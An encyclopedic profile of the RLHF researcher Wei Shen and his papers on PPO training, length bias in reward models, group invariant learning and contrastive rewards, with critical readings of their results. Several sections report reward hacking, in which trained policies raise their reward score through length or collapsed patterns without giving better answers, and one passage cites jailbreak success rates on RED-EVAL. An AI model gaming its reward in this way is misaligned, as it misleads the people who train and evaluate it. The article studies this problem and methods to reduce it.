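# Wei Shen of Fudan NLP: career and research on reinforcement learning from human feedback

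## Who Wei Shen is, and the other RLHF researcher of the same name

Wei Shen (沈蔚) is a Chinese machine-learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of a language model using a reward learned from human preferences. He entered the field as a master's student in the natural language processing (NLP) group at Fudan University in Shanghai. By June 2026 he was a senior research scientist at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. His best-known work concerns a flaw in reward models, which score a language model's answers during this training. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher whatever their content, and proposed a way to reduce the effect.

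Another RLHF researcher named Wei Shen has also worked at ByteDance, and readers could easily credit that researcher's papers to the wrong person.

### Career

Shen studied computer science at Huazhong University of Science and Technology from September 2016 to May 2020 and took his master's degree at Fudan between September 2021 and January 2024, according to his homepage. The homepage lists Xuanjing Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Tao Gui as his advisers. His older CV, which he wrote during his ByteDance internship, lists only Huang.

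According to the CV, before working on RLHF he spent the summer of 2021 as a software engineering intern at Ericsson and the following six months in a different Fudan lab, where he applied graph neural networks to the placement and routing of components on computer chips. Over the same winter he tested Chinese language models for TextFlint, a platform that measures how well NLP systems handle altered inputs. The first RLHF project on the CV is MOSS-RLHF, the Fudan group's open-source training code, which he joined in May 2023.

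Published papers confirm his time at Fudan. *Loose lips sink ships* gives his affiliation as Fudan's School of Computer Science, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists him as fifth author, in the Fudan NLP Group. All three advisers he names are coauthors of the second paper, which provides some independent support for his account of who supervised him.

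Shen's internship at ByteDance began in August 2023 and ran into 2024. On his CV, he places it in the Responsible AI team of ByteDance AI Lab, under Yang Liu and Xiaoying Zhang; on his homepage, he writes "ByteDance Seed / AI Lab" and mentions Yang Liu and Hang Li. Footnotes in two papers confirm the internship. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) states that its two lead authors did the work while interning at ByteDance Inc. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is described as a product of Shen's internship at ByteDance Research. The label "Seed" appears only on the homepage and could cause confusion, because ByteDance Seed is also the affiliation on a 2025 RLHF paper that he did not write.

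From 2024 to 2025, Shen was a research scientist at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, on a reinforcement-learning team that he says Dong Yan led. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists both Shen and Yan at Baichuan. The two had probably worked together before Shen joined the company, since *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists Yan at Baichuan but Shen still at Fudan.

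He moved to Skywork AI in 2025. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from May of that year, lists him among 17 authors, all under the Skywork name. Two months later, he was listed first among the five core contributors to *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (Shen, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

The affiliations on his papers independently support Shen's links to Fudan, ByteDance, Baichuan and Skywork. The Huazhong degree, the exact dates, the job titles and Yan's role as team leader come only from Shen's own pages, though nothing in the papers contradicts them. His homepage also lists a "NeurIPS Best Paper" and an "ICLR Spotlight" without naming either paper. His CV places *Secrets of RLHF* at a workshop during NeurIPS 2023, so the first award may be a workshop prize rather than one of the conference's main awards.

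### The other Wei Shen

The other Wei Shen goes by Swtheking online. Swtheking's own page lists a National Scholarship at Nanjing University in 2016, with a note that it meant first place among master's students. The Fudan Shen began his undergraduate degree at Huazhong in September of that year, so the dates alone are close to conclusive evidence that they are different people.

The publication record also suggests that they are two different people. The computer science bibliography dblp uses numbers to distinguish at least six researchers called Wei Shen, and gives the Nanjing one a separate entry, with Baidu (2023–2024) and then ByteDance as later affiliations. Papers in that entry go back to 2016, when the Fudan Shen was a first-year undergraduate, and the early ones concern cloud computing and crowdsensing, the collection of data from many people's phones. Wanchun Dou of Nanjing University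 coauthored papers in it in both 2016 and 2025. In April 2024, dblp listed several of the Fudan papers, including the second part of *Secrets of RLHF*, on a different page, for the name without a number.

The numbered entry is good but imperfect evidence. It includes the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2021 medical-imaging paper with dozens of authors. This paper is unlike the others on the list and may be by yet another Wei Shen.

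Two RLHF papers by the namesake are relevant here. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) appears twice in the dblp entry, as a 2024 preprint on code generation with Shen as first author and as a longer paper at the ICML conference in 2025 with Chuheng Zhang as first author. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came out of ByteDance Seed in March 2025.

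The dblp entry does not contain the data-scaling paper, so the link comes from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers. The activity feed of the user Swtheking, real name Wei Shen, records that he "authored" the paper. A later copy of his profile shows Nanjing University as an organisation and lists six papers, including the data-scaling paper, *Policy Filtration* and two others that are also in the dblp entry. The correspondence addresses on the two RLHF papers also have nearly identical user names.

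Zhang and colleagues start from the finding that a reward model's high and low scores are more reliable than its middling ones. Their method generates several answers to each prompt, ranks them by score and trains mainly on those with more reliable scores, for instance only the best and the worst. The data-scaling paper is about prompts. Its method selects new prompts on which the model's answers score low, trains on maths and coding first, and combines a reward model that compares answers with programs that check them directly.

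The two researchers are easy to confuse because the Fudan Shen spent his internship at ByteDance working on training with an unreliable reward model, and the Nanjing Shen has published on the same problem, in one case from ByteDance. Coauthors' names don't always distinguish them either. A Jian Xie appears on both the Baichuan reward-model paper and a 2022 paper in the Nanjing researcher's entry, and a Liang Zeng appears on both the Skywork Open Reasoner report and a 2021 paper in that entry. Each name may or may not refer to the same person on both papers. The Fudan Shen's homepage is better evidence that the Baichuan and Skywork papers are his, since he claims the Skywork report by name there and describes reward-modelling work in Dong Yan's team at Baichuan.

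### How RLHF works

The papers Shen wrote at Fudan and ByteDance all build on the same pipeline, which has three stages.

First, developers take a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. The result is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

Next comes the reward model. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such pairs, the researchers train a model to predict the choices. Usually they start from a copy of the SFT model and add a final layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with human choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers one answer to another at σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes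 any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, σ(−1.5) would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, so training would push the scores hard in the other direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 2.0 is therefore not an absolute measure of quality.

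In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. In most of Shen's early papers, that algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model, to estimate at each token how well the answer is likely to turn out. A token's advantage, A, is how much better the result looks with that token than it does on average from the same point. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

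The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a good token earns nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one earns nothing further once its probability has fallen by 20%. This keeps one lucky or unlucky batch of answers from wrecking the policy. It does not make the procedure easy to run. Zheng and colleagues point out that PPO for language models has to coordinate four models (the policy, the value model, the reward model and a reference copy of the SFT model), and that it is sensitive to its settings.

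The reference copy is there for the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rather than the raw score, the policy receives

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence. In their length-bias experiments Shen and colleagues set β to 0.05. If training had made every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than it was under the SFT model, the logarithm would come to about 9.8 and the deduction to about 0.49. They also clipped the reward model's normalised scores at 0.8, so a drift that looks tiny at each token could cost more than half of the most an answer could earn.

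In their group-learning paper, Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using a classification loss that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and Shen and colleagues use it as one of the baselines in the contrastive-rewards paper.

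Zheng and colleagues' second reason for the KL penalty points to the main weakness of RLHF. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons by people who make mistakes and disagree with one another. If the answers they preferred also tended to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. Testing it on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem, because the preferred answers there tend to be longer too. PPO then trains the policy to raise the score, whether the increase comes from a better answer or from an error in the reward model. Such errors become easier to find as the policy moves away from the text the reward model learned from. When the policy gains a higher score without giving a better answer, this is called reward hacking, though some of the papers call it reward gaming or overoptimization. The KL penalty slows it down, but a penalty strong enough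 to stop the policy from finding the errors may also stop it from finding real improvements.

In the namesake's data-scaling paper, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance Seed added five million new prompts to an existing one million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On roughly 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answer above 0.5, which was supposed to mean the answer was better than the reference. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references, and reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

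## Work at Fudan: stable PPO training and length bias

Shen's first RLHF papers came from a large team. Tao Gui and Qi Zhang led the RLHF group within the Fudan NLP Lab, which Xuanjing Huang heads, according to the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin in *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023). Xipeng Qiu, another of Shen's advisers, coauthored both parts of *Secrets of RLHF*. Fellow students Rui Zheng and Shihan Dou led the first part with Songyang Gao, and Zheng later shared first authorship with Shen on the length-bias paper.

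In July 2023, the team's public project, MOSS-RLHF, released its PPO training code, reward models for Chinese and English, and an English language model before and after RLHF. The first *Secrets of RLHF* paper came out the same month. On his CV, Shen writes that he was mainly responsible for the English branch of the code and for exploring how various techniques affect PPO. The paper lists him as fifth author, while his CV lists him as fourth. The citation on the project's own page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), also lists him fourth, so he probably copied a different version of the author list.

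This paper is almost certainly the unnamed "NeurIPS Best Paper" on his homepage. According to the project page, it won the best-paper award at the NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following, and Huang lists the same award. The workshop version, by Zheng, Dou and colleagues, had a different title, *Delve into PPO*, but its abstract was nearly identical and Shen was again listed fifth. NeurIPS's *Oral Presentations* (2023) includes it among the workshop's talks. Both announcements of the award come from its winners, but their details match.

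### PPO-max

The project began because PPO training of language models often failed in ways that the usual measures of progress did not reveal. When Zheng and colleagues ran a standard version of PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy had settled into a few high-scoring patterns, a form of reward hacking that the researchers call pattern collapse.

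They compared good and bad training runs and chose three measurements that reveal the collapse. The first is the average length of the answers, because collapsed models wrote uniformly longer ones. The second is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model; it fell as the model repeated the same patterns. The third is the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model, which grew as the policy drifted into text that the reward model had not been trained to score. All three can be computed during training without anyone reading the answers.

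The group then tested the many small adjustments that reinforcement-learning researchers make to PPO, some of which act on the reward. Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising it (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and then clipping extreme values worked better at first. But even with a tight clip of 0.3, length, KL divergence and the other measurements kept climbing, which suggested that the collapse would come later.

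Constraints on the policy itself mattered more. The KL penalty, applied at every token with a weight of 0.05, kept training stable for much longer. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect. PPO's built-in clip on each update could not replace the KL penalty, and changing the clip value made little difference. This is probably because the clip limits only single steps, and many small steps can still add up to a large drift from the SFT model. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, could also stabilise training, but in the paper's tests a 10% change in one threshold made it fail.

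PPO-max is the combination they recommend:

- normalise and clip the rewards, using the mean and variance of past batches;
- add the token-level KL penalty;
- start the value model from the reward model, and train it alone before PPO begins;
- train only on recently generated answers, by keeping the store of past answers small;
- clip the gradients and the value model's loss;
- mix in some of the original text-prediction training, to limit the loss of general language ability.

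The contribution was finding which of these existing parts worked together on a language model. The combination stayed stable for 10,000 training steps. On English prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%. On ordinary requests for help, the margin was much smaller, 44% to 30%. With GPT-4 as judge, the English model's losses to the ChatGPT of the time on harmful prompts fell from 45% to 24%.

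The evidence for the individual parts is weaker than for the whole. The group ran most of the comparisons on a subset of its Chinese data with a 7-billion-parameter model, and judged them largely by training curves. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed more for stability than the best final performance, and that they could not predict the final model's quality from the reward score.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), with Shen as seventh author, revised the conclusion about the KL penalty. The team trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and found that on average the ten disagreed with the human label in about a quarter of the pairs. They then flipped or softened suspect labels. PPO with the resulting reward models stayed stable without a KL penalty, so the penalty in Part I had probably been partly compensating for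 bad labels.

### The evidence for length bias

The first *Secrets* paper touched on length bias, which Shen studied next. In the Chinese test pairs where the reward model's scores conflicted most with human judgments, the higher-scoring answer was notably longer and tended to include invented facts. For example, one answer to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is gave his correct birthplace and titles in one line, but the reward model gave a significantly higher score to a longer answer with a false birth date and a false career.

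*Loose lips sink ships*, published in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in 2023, makes this the main topic. Shen and colleagues took 4,000 answers from an SFT model, scored them with an ordinary reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons (HH-RLHF), and plotted score against length. Longer answers tended to score higher. They describe the correlation as strong, but the coefficients in their appendix are more modest. For reward models built on BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, three open language models, the Spearman correlation between reward and length on the HH-RLHF evaluation set was 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18. (Spearman correlation compares rankings: 1 means that the longest answer always scores highest, and 0 means no relation.)

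Such a correlation does not prove a bias, since longer answers might be better. A small experiment on summarising Reddit posts gives stronger evidence, because a summary is supposed to be short. The average summary length was 51 with the KL penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% to 42%.

The best evidence came at almost the same time from another group, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). In *A Long Way to Go*, they studied three datasets and sorted answers into groups of similar length before comparing them. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, only 2% of the reward gained through PPO remained once length was held constant. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based on length alone and trained a policy on it. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, against 58% for normal PPO. On a dialogue dataset,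 the length-only reward did slightly better than the reward model, 64% to 63%.

Singhal and colleagues also looked for the cause of the length bias. The preferred answer was longer in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset, a fairly slight imbalance. But the pairs that reward models learned most confidently were mostly those where the longer answer was preferred, and when the models were confidently wrong, it was usually because they had favored the longer answer. Length is so easy to learn that a slight tendency in the data became a strong one in the model.

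### Separating length from quality

Shen and colleagues tried to fix the reward model by training two models together and keeping one. The main expert is a normal reward model with 7 billion parameters. The bias expert, a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, is meant to absorb the effect of length so that the main expert doesn't learn it.

The bias expert is given no explicit definition of length. Three design choices are meant to push it towards simple patterns. It is small, it has a higher learning rate than the main expert, and its input has random noise added to the numbers that represent each token, which blurs the meaning of the words but doesn't change how many there are. The paper is inconsistent about the learning rate, giving it as "typically three times" the main expert's in the description of the method but only 1.6 times in the experimental settings.

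To combine the two, they use a product of experts, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002 and that other researchers had since used to remove biases from language models. The formula in the paper is

r̂(x, y) = Softmax(log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y))

and r̂ then takes the place of r in the usual pairwise loss. As printed, this cannot be quite right. Rewards can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm; several of the average rewards in the paper's own results are around −1. The authors probably meant to multiply the probabilities that the two experts give to the human choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying those probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one is the same as adding the experts' scores, so the loss becomes

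loss = −log σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias)

where each Δ is an expert's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The strength of the push on the main expert is the slope of this loss, 1 − σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias).

Suppose the main expert scores both answers in a pair equally, so Δ_main is 0. Without the bias expert, it would receive a push of 0.50 towards the preferred answer. If the preferred answer is longer and the bias expert scores it 1.5 higher, the push falls to 0.18, because length already accounts for most of the preference. If people preferred the shorter answer instead, the bias expert would score that answer 1.5 lower and the push would rise to 0.82. The main expert therefore learns over four times as much when people prefer the shorter answer as when they prefer the longer one.

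After training, the researchers discard the bias expert, and PPO uses only the main expert's scores. The method adds some computation to reward-model training but none to PPO.

The method depends on the bias expert learning little besides length, and the paper's figures raise some doubt about that. In tests with BLOOMZ models of several sizes, the bias expert predicted human choices almost as well as the main expert. With the largest model, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. Always choosing the longer answer was right at most 63% of the time on the datasets that Singhal and colleagues checked. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the bias expert had learned more than length. If so, the method may also steer the main expert away from some genuine signs of quality.

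### What the method achieved

Policies trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers in all six comparisons with ordinary PPO. The largest changes were for Alpaca. On HH-RLHF, its average answer length was 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after ordinary PPO and 586 after the new method, so the new method prevented more than half of the increase. The paper does not give a unit, but the lengths are probably in characters, not tokens, since a sample answer of about 175 words has a listed length of 1,024.

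The Spearman correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca and from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.5% for BLOOMZ.

Shen and colleagues also state that their method achieves higher reward than ordinary PPO. Their main results don't support this as a general claim. These are the scores from the ordinary LLaMA reward model, with the average lengths:

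| Dataset | Policy | Reward, ordinary PPO | Reward, new method | Length, ordinary PPO | Length, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | BLOOMZ | 1.082 | 1.867 | 513 | 507 |
| HH-RLHF | LLaMA | 1.580 | 1.474 | 503 | 485 |
| HH-RLHF | Alpaca | 2.052 | 2.041 | 689 | 586 |
| rm-static | BLOOMZ | 1.599 | 1.688 | 517 | 501 |
| rm-static | LLaMA | 2.101 | 2.045 | 513 | 489 |
| rm-static | Alpaca | 2.563 | 2.587 | 721 | 617 |

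The new method scores lower in three of the six rows. Of the four other reward models used, the one based on GPT-J scores it lower in all six.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, because a reward model biased toward length will give lower scores to a policy that writes less. But the two reward models trained with the new method also scored ordinary PPO higher in half of the comparisons. The authors also trained one Alpaca policy with only the bias expert's scores, as a baseline that should have been bad. On rm-static, four of the five reward models, including both of the supposedly debiased ones, gave it the highest score of any Alpaca policy. Either the debiased models still reward the patterns that the bias expert learned, or the bias expert learned something useful. In either case, average reward is a poor way to judge this method.

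The human evaluation is more persuasive. Counting a tie as half a win, people gave the new method 57.5% against ordinary PPO and 54.2% against the SFT model. GPT-4 gave it 59.6% against ordinary PPO. Automated judges often rate long answers higher, so a win by the shorter answers is, if anything, more impressive. The weak point is the sample, which Shen and colleagues call limited without giving its size. With 100 comparisons, chance would typically move such a percentage by up to five points.

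They also note that the method reduces length bias but may not remove it, and that they tested it on only two datasets, both from Anthropic's preference data. They did not know whether larger datasets would have the same bias.

### Later work on length bias

Singhal and colleagues had tried simpler remedies, and none worked in every setting. One was the reward normalisation from the first *Secrets* paper, which they call reward scaling. On WebGPT it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss of quality. On the dialogue dataset it shortened answers a little, and simulated judges preferred them to those from normal PPO only 41% of the time. Balancing the training data so that longer answers did not win more often barely reduced the correlation with length on the dialogue dataset.

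The next year Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept the idea of separating length from quality but dropped the second model. Their reward model has two output layers on one shared network, one for quality and one for length, and the ranking loss uses the sum of their scores. A further term tells each layer what to do:

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Minimising the term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. *ODIN* then discards the length layer before reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues did with their bias expert. Because *ODIN* measures length directly, it doesn't rely on a small model to discover it from noisy text, and the quality score's correlation with length almost disappeared. Chen and colleagues also improved the evaluation by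 training many policies with different settings and comparing their quality at equal length. Their method did better than ordinary reward models, even with a length penalty added.

Removing the correlation entirely may go too far. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that people sometimes want a long answer, such as when they ask for an explanation, and that a reward model should account for this. On WebGPT, they found that *ODIN* reduced the reward model's accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%, and balancing the data reduced it to 59.1%. Their method, which adds a third layer to adjust how much length counts based on the prompt, reached 63.2%.

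Bu and colleagues list Shen's method among those that lose accuracy by suppressing length, but they did not test it, and accuracy rose slightly in Shen's own experiments. This may be because his correction was milder and left his reward models with much of their correlation with length. Accuracy can't settle whether a correction is right, because a reward model scores higher if it shares any mistaken preference for length that the annotators have. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is really independent of length.

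*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by using maths problems, whose answers are plainly right or wrong. For each problem the researchers compare a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. They require only that length make no difference between equally correct answers and never lift a wrong answer above a right one. Shen and colleagues had no such test in 2023. Their correlations show that reward depended less on length after the correction, but not how much of the original dependence was a mistake.

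## The ByteDance internship: training with an unreliable reward model

Shen tried to repair the reward model in the length-bias work, but at ByteDance he mostly accepted that it would make errors and changed the reinforcement learning instead. Three papers credit the internship in footnotes: the two already mentioned and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024), on which he is third author.

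None of the three papers confirms the team names on Shen's CV or homepage, and "Seed" may be a later name for the part of the company where he worked. Yang Liu and Xiaoying Zhang, whom he lists as supervisors on his CV, coauthored both papers from March 2024, which supports that listing. Hang Li, whom Shen mentions on his homepage, did not coauthor any of the three.

Neither supervisor coauthored the first paper, from October 2023. It probably grew out of the Fudan group's earlier work on PPO, since it came out only two months after the internship began and ten of its twelve authors, including Shen, give Fudan as their affiliation.

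### Group invariant learning

Shen and Rui Zheng share first authorship of this paper, which was published at the ICLR conference in 2024. It is probably the unnamed "ICLR Spotlight" on Shen's homepage, because his CV lists no other ICLR submission. The proceedings confirm the publication but don't mention a Spotlight, so the only evidence for the award is his own account.

PPO maximises the average return, where an answer's return is the total reward it earns. A policy can raise that average by improving quickly on easy prompts and neglecting hard ones, and the quick gains may come from reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues wanted a policy that performs about equally well on both. The prompts had no difficulty labels, so the team trained a classifier to sort them into easy and hard during reinforcement learning.

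The classifier is an extra output on PPO's value model. For each answer, it estimates the probability that the answer belongs to each of two groups. Its training objective is to make the variance between the groups' average returns as large as possible, which pushes high-return answers into one group and low-return answers into the other. The policy's objective pulls the other way:

average return − β × variance between the groups

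The two take turns updating, so the classifier keeps looking for the widest gap and the policy keeps trying to close it.

Suppose the easy and hard groups are the same size and have average returns of 10 and 4. The variance between the two averages is the square of half their difference, or 9. With β at 0.01, as in the main experiments, raising the hard group's return by 1 improves the objective by about 0.53, while raising the easy group's by 1 improves it by about 0.47, so the objective slightly favors improvement on hard prompts.

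A large β would create an incentive to give worse answers. With β = 1 in the same example, lowering the easy group's return by 1 would improve the objective by 2.25, because the narrower gap would outweigh the worse answers. This may be why the method lost to PPO with a KL penalty at that setting, both on harmful prompts (27.4% wins to 36.9% losses) and on summaries. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the method beats PPO for any β from 0.01 to 0.1, but at 0.05 it narrowly lost on summaries, 28.9% to 30.8%.

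They also made the KL penalty depend on the group:

reward − η × P(easy group) × KL

With η at 0.05, an answer that the classifier places in the easy group with 90% probability has a penalty weight of 0.045. If the probability is 20%, the weight is only 0.01, and the policy can move further from the SFT model to find a better answer. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the weight never rises above the ordinary η. The change therefore only loosens the penalty on hard data, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a larger penalty for easy data.

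The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, human judges preferred the new method to PPO with a KL penalty in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred PPO in 25.8% and called 35.5% ties. The new method also won on ordinary requests for help (28.5% to 10.8%) and on summaries of Reddit posts (37.1% to 20.2%). DPO, a much simpler algorithm, did nearly as well as the new method on harmful prompts. Human judges preferred the new method by 30.5% to 26.5%, and GPT-4's judgments were almost evenly split, 29.6% to 29.5%. DPO lost by more on the other two tasks.

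Most of the gain came from the variance penalty. When the researchers removed it and kept only the adaptive KL penalty, the margin over ordinary PPO on harmful prompts fell from 14.5 points to 1. When they removed the adaptive KL penalty instead, the margin fell to 6.7 points. They used only GPT-4 to judge these tests and told it to assess "potential harm" even when comparing summaries, which is a strange criterion for summary quality.

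The group tested generalisation on safety prompts and news articles from datasets not used in training. When its summaries were compared with those of PPO without a KL penalty, the method lost 32.2% of the time on the familiar Reddit posts and 12.8% on the news articles. This is encouraging, but PPO without the penalty is a weak baseline that often became unstable in these experiments.

The paper's significance test is also weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues assume that two equally good methods would produce equal numbers of wins, ties and losses, and they find significant departures from that ratio. But two identical models could easily tie on 60% of prompts and split the rest evenly, which would also be a significant departure given enough prompts. A proper test would compare wins with losses.

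### Contrastive rewards

The next paper, from March 2024, has a simpler method. Shen is listed first and shares first authorship with Xiaoying Zhang. Before reinforcement learning starts, Shen and colleagues have the SFT model write k answers to every training prompt and score them with the reward model. During PPO, they subtract the average of those scores from the score of the policy's answer:

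contrastive reward = r(x, y) − average of r(x, SFT answers)

Suppose five SFT answers to an easy question score 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and the policy's answer scores 2.3. The contrastive reward is 0.3, the policy's score minus the SFT average of 2.0. On a hard question, the SFT answers average −1.0 and the policy's answer scores 0, so the contrastive reward is 1.0. Raw scores would give the easy answer a much higher reward, even though the policy improved much more on the hard question.

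Subtraction makes sense because only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. If a reward model scores every answer about cooking two points too high, subtraction cancels the error. GRPO, which Shen used later, also compares each answer with others to the same prompt, but those other answers come from the current policy.

Subtracting the precomputed average can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, because it lowers the reward for every answer to that prompt by the same amount. Any benefit must come from making learning easier. PPO's value model already predicts how well the policy will do on each prompt, and subtracting the average leaves it less to predict.

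#### The theorem about noisy rewards

Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the method should help when the reward model is unreliable. They simplify rewards to 0 or 1 and define two error rates: c0 is the probability that a bad answer receives a 1, and c1 is the probability that a good answer receives a 0. The theorem gives the expected contrastive reward as

(1 − c0 − c1) × P(the two rewards differ) × (2P(good answer) − 1)

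If both error rates are 0.1, the first factor is 0.8. If both are 0.3, it is 0.4, so a prompt with these error rates has half as much influence on training. If both are 0.5, the reward model does no better than chance and the factor is 0.

As stated, however, the theorem is wrong. Suppose that the reward model makes no errors and that the policy and the SFT model each write a good answer 90% of the time, independently. Neither is better, so the expected difference must be 0. But the rewards differ 18% of the time, so the formula gives 1 × 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144. The proof mistakenly treats the chance that the two rewards agree as unrelated to their values.

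The error-rate factor survives in a simpler formula. If the reward model has the same error rates for both models' answers, the expected contrastive reward is

(1 − c0 − c1) × (P − Q)

where P is the policy's probability of writing a good answer and Q is the SFT model's. But the expected reward in ordinary PPO is c0 + (1 − c0 − c1) × P, which contains the same factor. An unreliable reward model weakens the training signal with or without the subtraction. What the subtraction removes is the part of the reward that has nothing to do with the policy's improvement.

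#### Results

The researchers tested the method on three datasets with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. If it picked the same winner both times, they accepted the verdict; otherwise three people voted. These are the results against PPO, in percent, with margins in percentage points:

| Task | Win | Tie | Lose | Margin | Margin, GPT-4 alone |
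|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4 | 52.9 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Helpfulness | 58.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 9.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| PKU safety data | 36.7 | 32.7 | 30.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Shen and colleagues claim a margin of about 20% over PPO. The four margins average 18.7 points, so the claim is fair as a rough summary, but the margin on the safety data is only about 6 points.

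Two rows contain errors. The summary row adds up to 103%. The helpfulness row differs from a later table in the same paper, which gives 48.0% wins, 22.5% ties and 29.5% losses for what should be the same comparison, a margin of 18.5 points. The later figures are more likely to be right, because the numbers in the helpfulness row were probably copied by mistake from another comparison, against DPO on summaries. The numbers in the two comparisons are identical, and they are whole percentages while every other helpfulness result has a fraction.

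The later table compares results using different numbers of SFT answers. On helpfulness, the margin was 2.9 points with one answer, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five, as one would expect if a larger sample gives a steadier average. On summaries, the table marks gains of 3 points with one answer and 15 with three, but these were losses if the columns are in the same order as in the other rows.

The small sample size is another limitation. The harmlessness, helpfulness and summary tests used about 100 prompts each, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 13 to 18 points. Larger tests with two outside reward models gave mixed results. PairRM scored the new method higher than PPO in 75% to 77% of comparisons on every dataset. UltraRM scored it higher in 74% of comparisons on summaries, but only 54% on Anthropic's data and 52% on the safety data.

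The team also trained versions of Mistral 7B, another open model, and tested them on two standard benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of 10, the contrastive version reached 6.90 and ordinary PPO 6.88, a negligible difference. The gap was wider on RED-EVAL, a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers. On average, these attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against the starting model, 11.6% after PPO and 4.3% with contrastive rewards.

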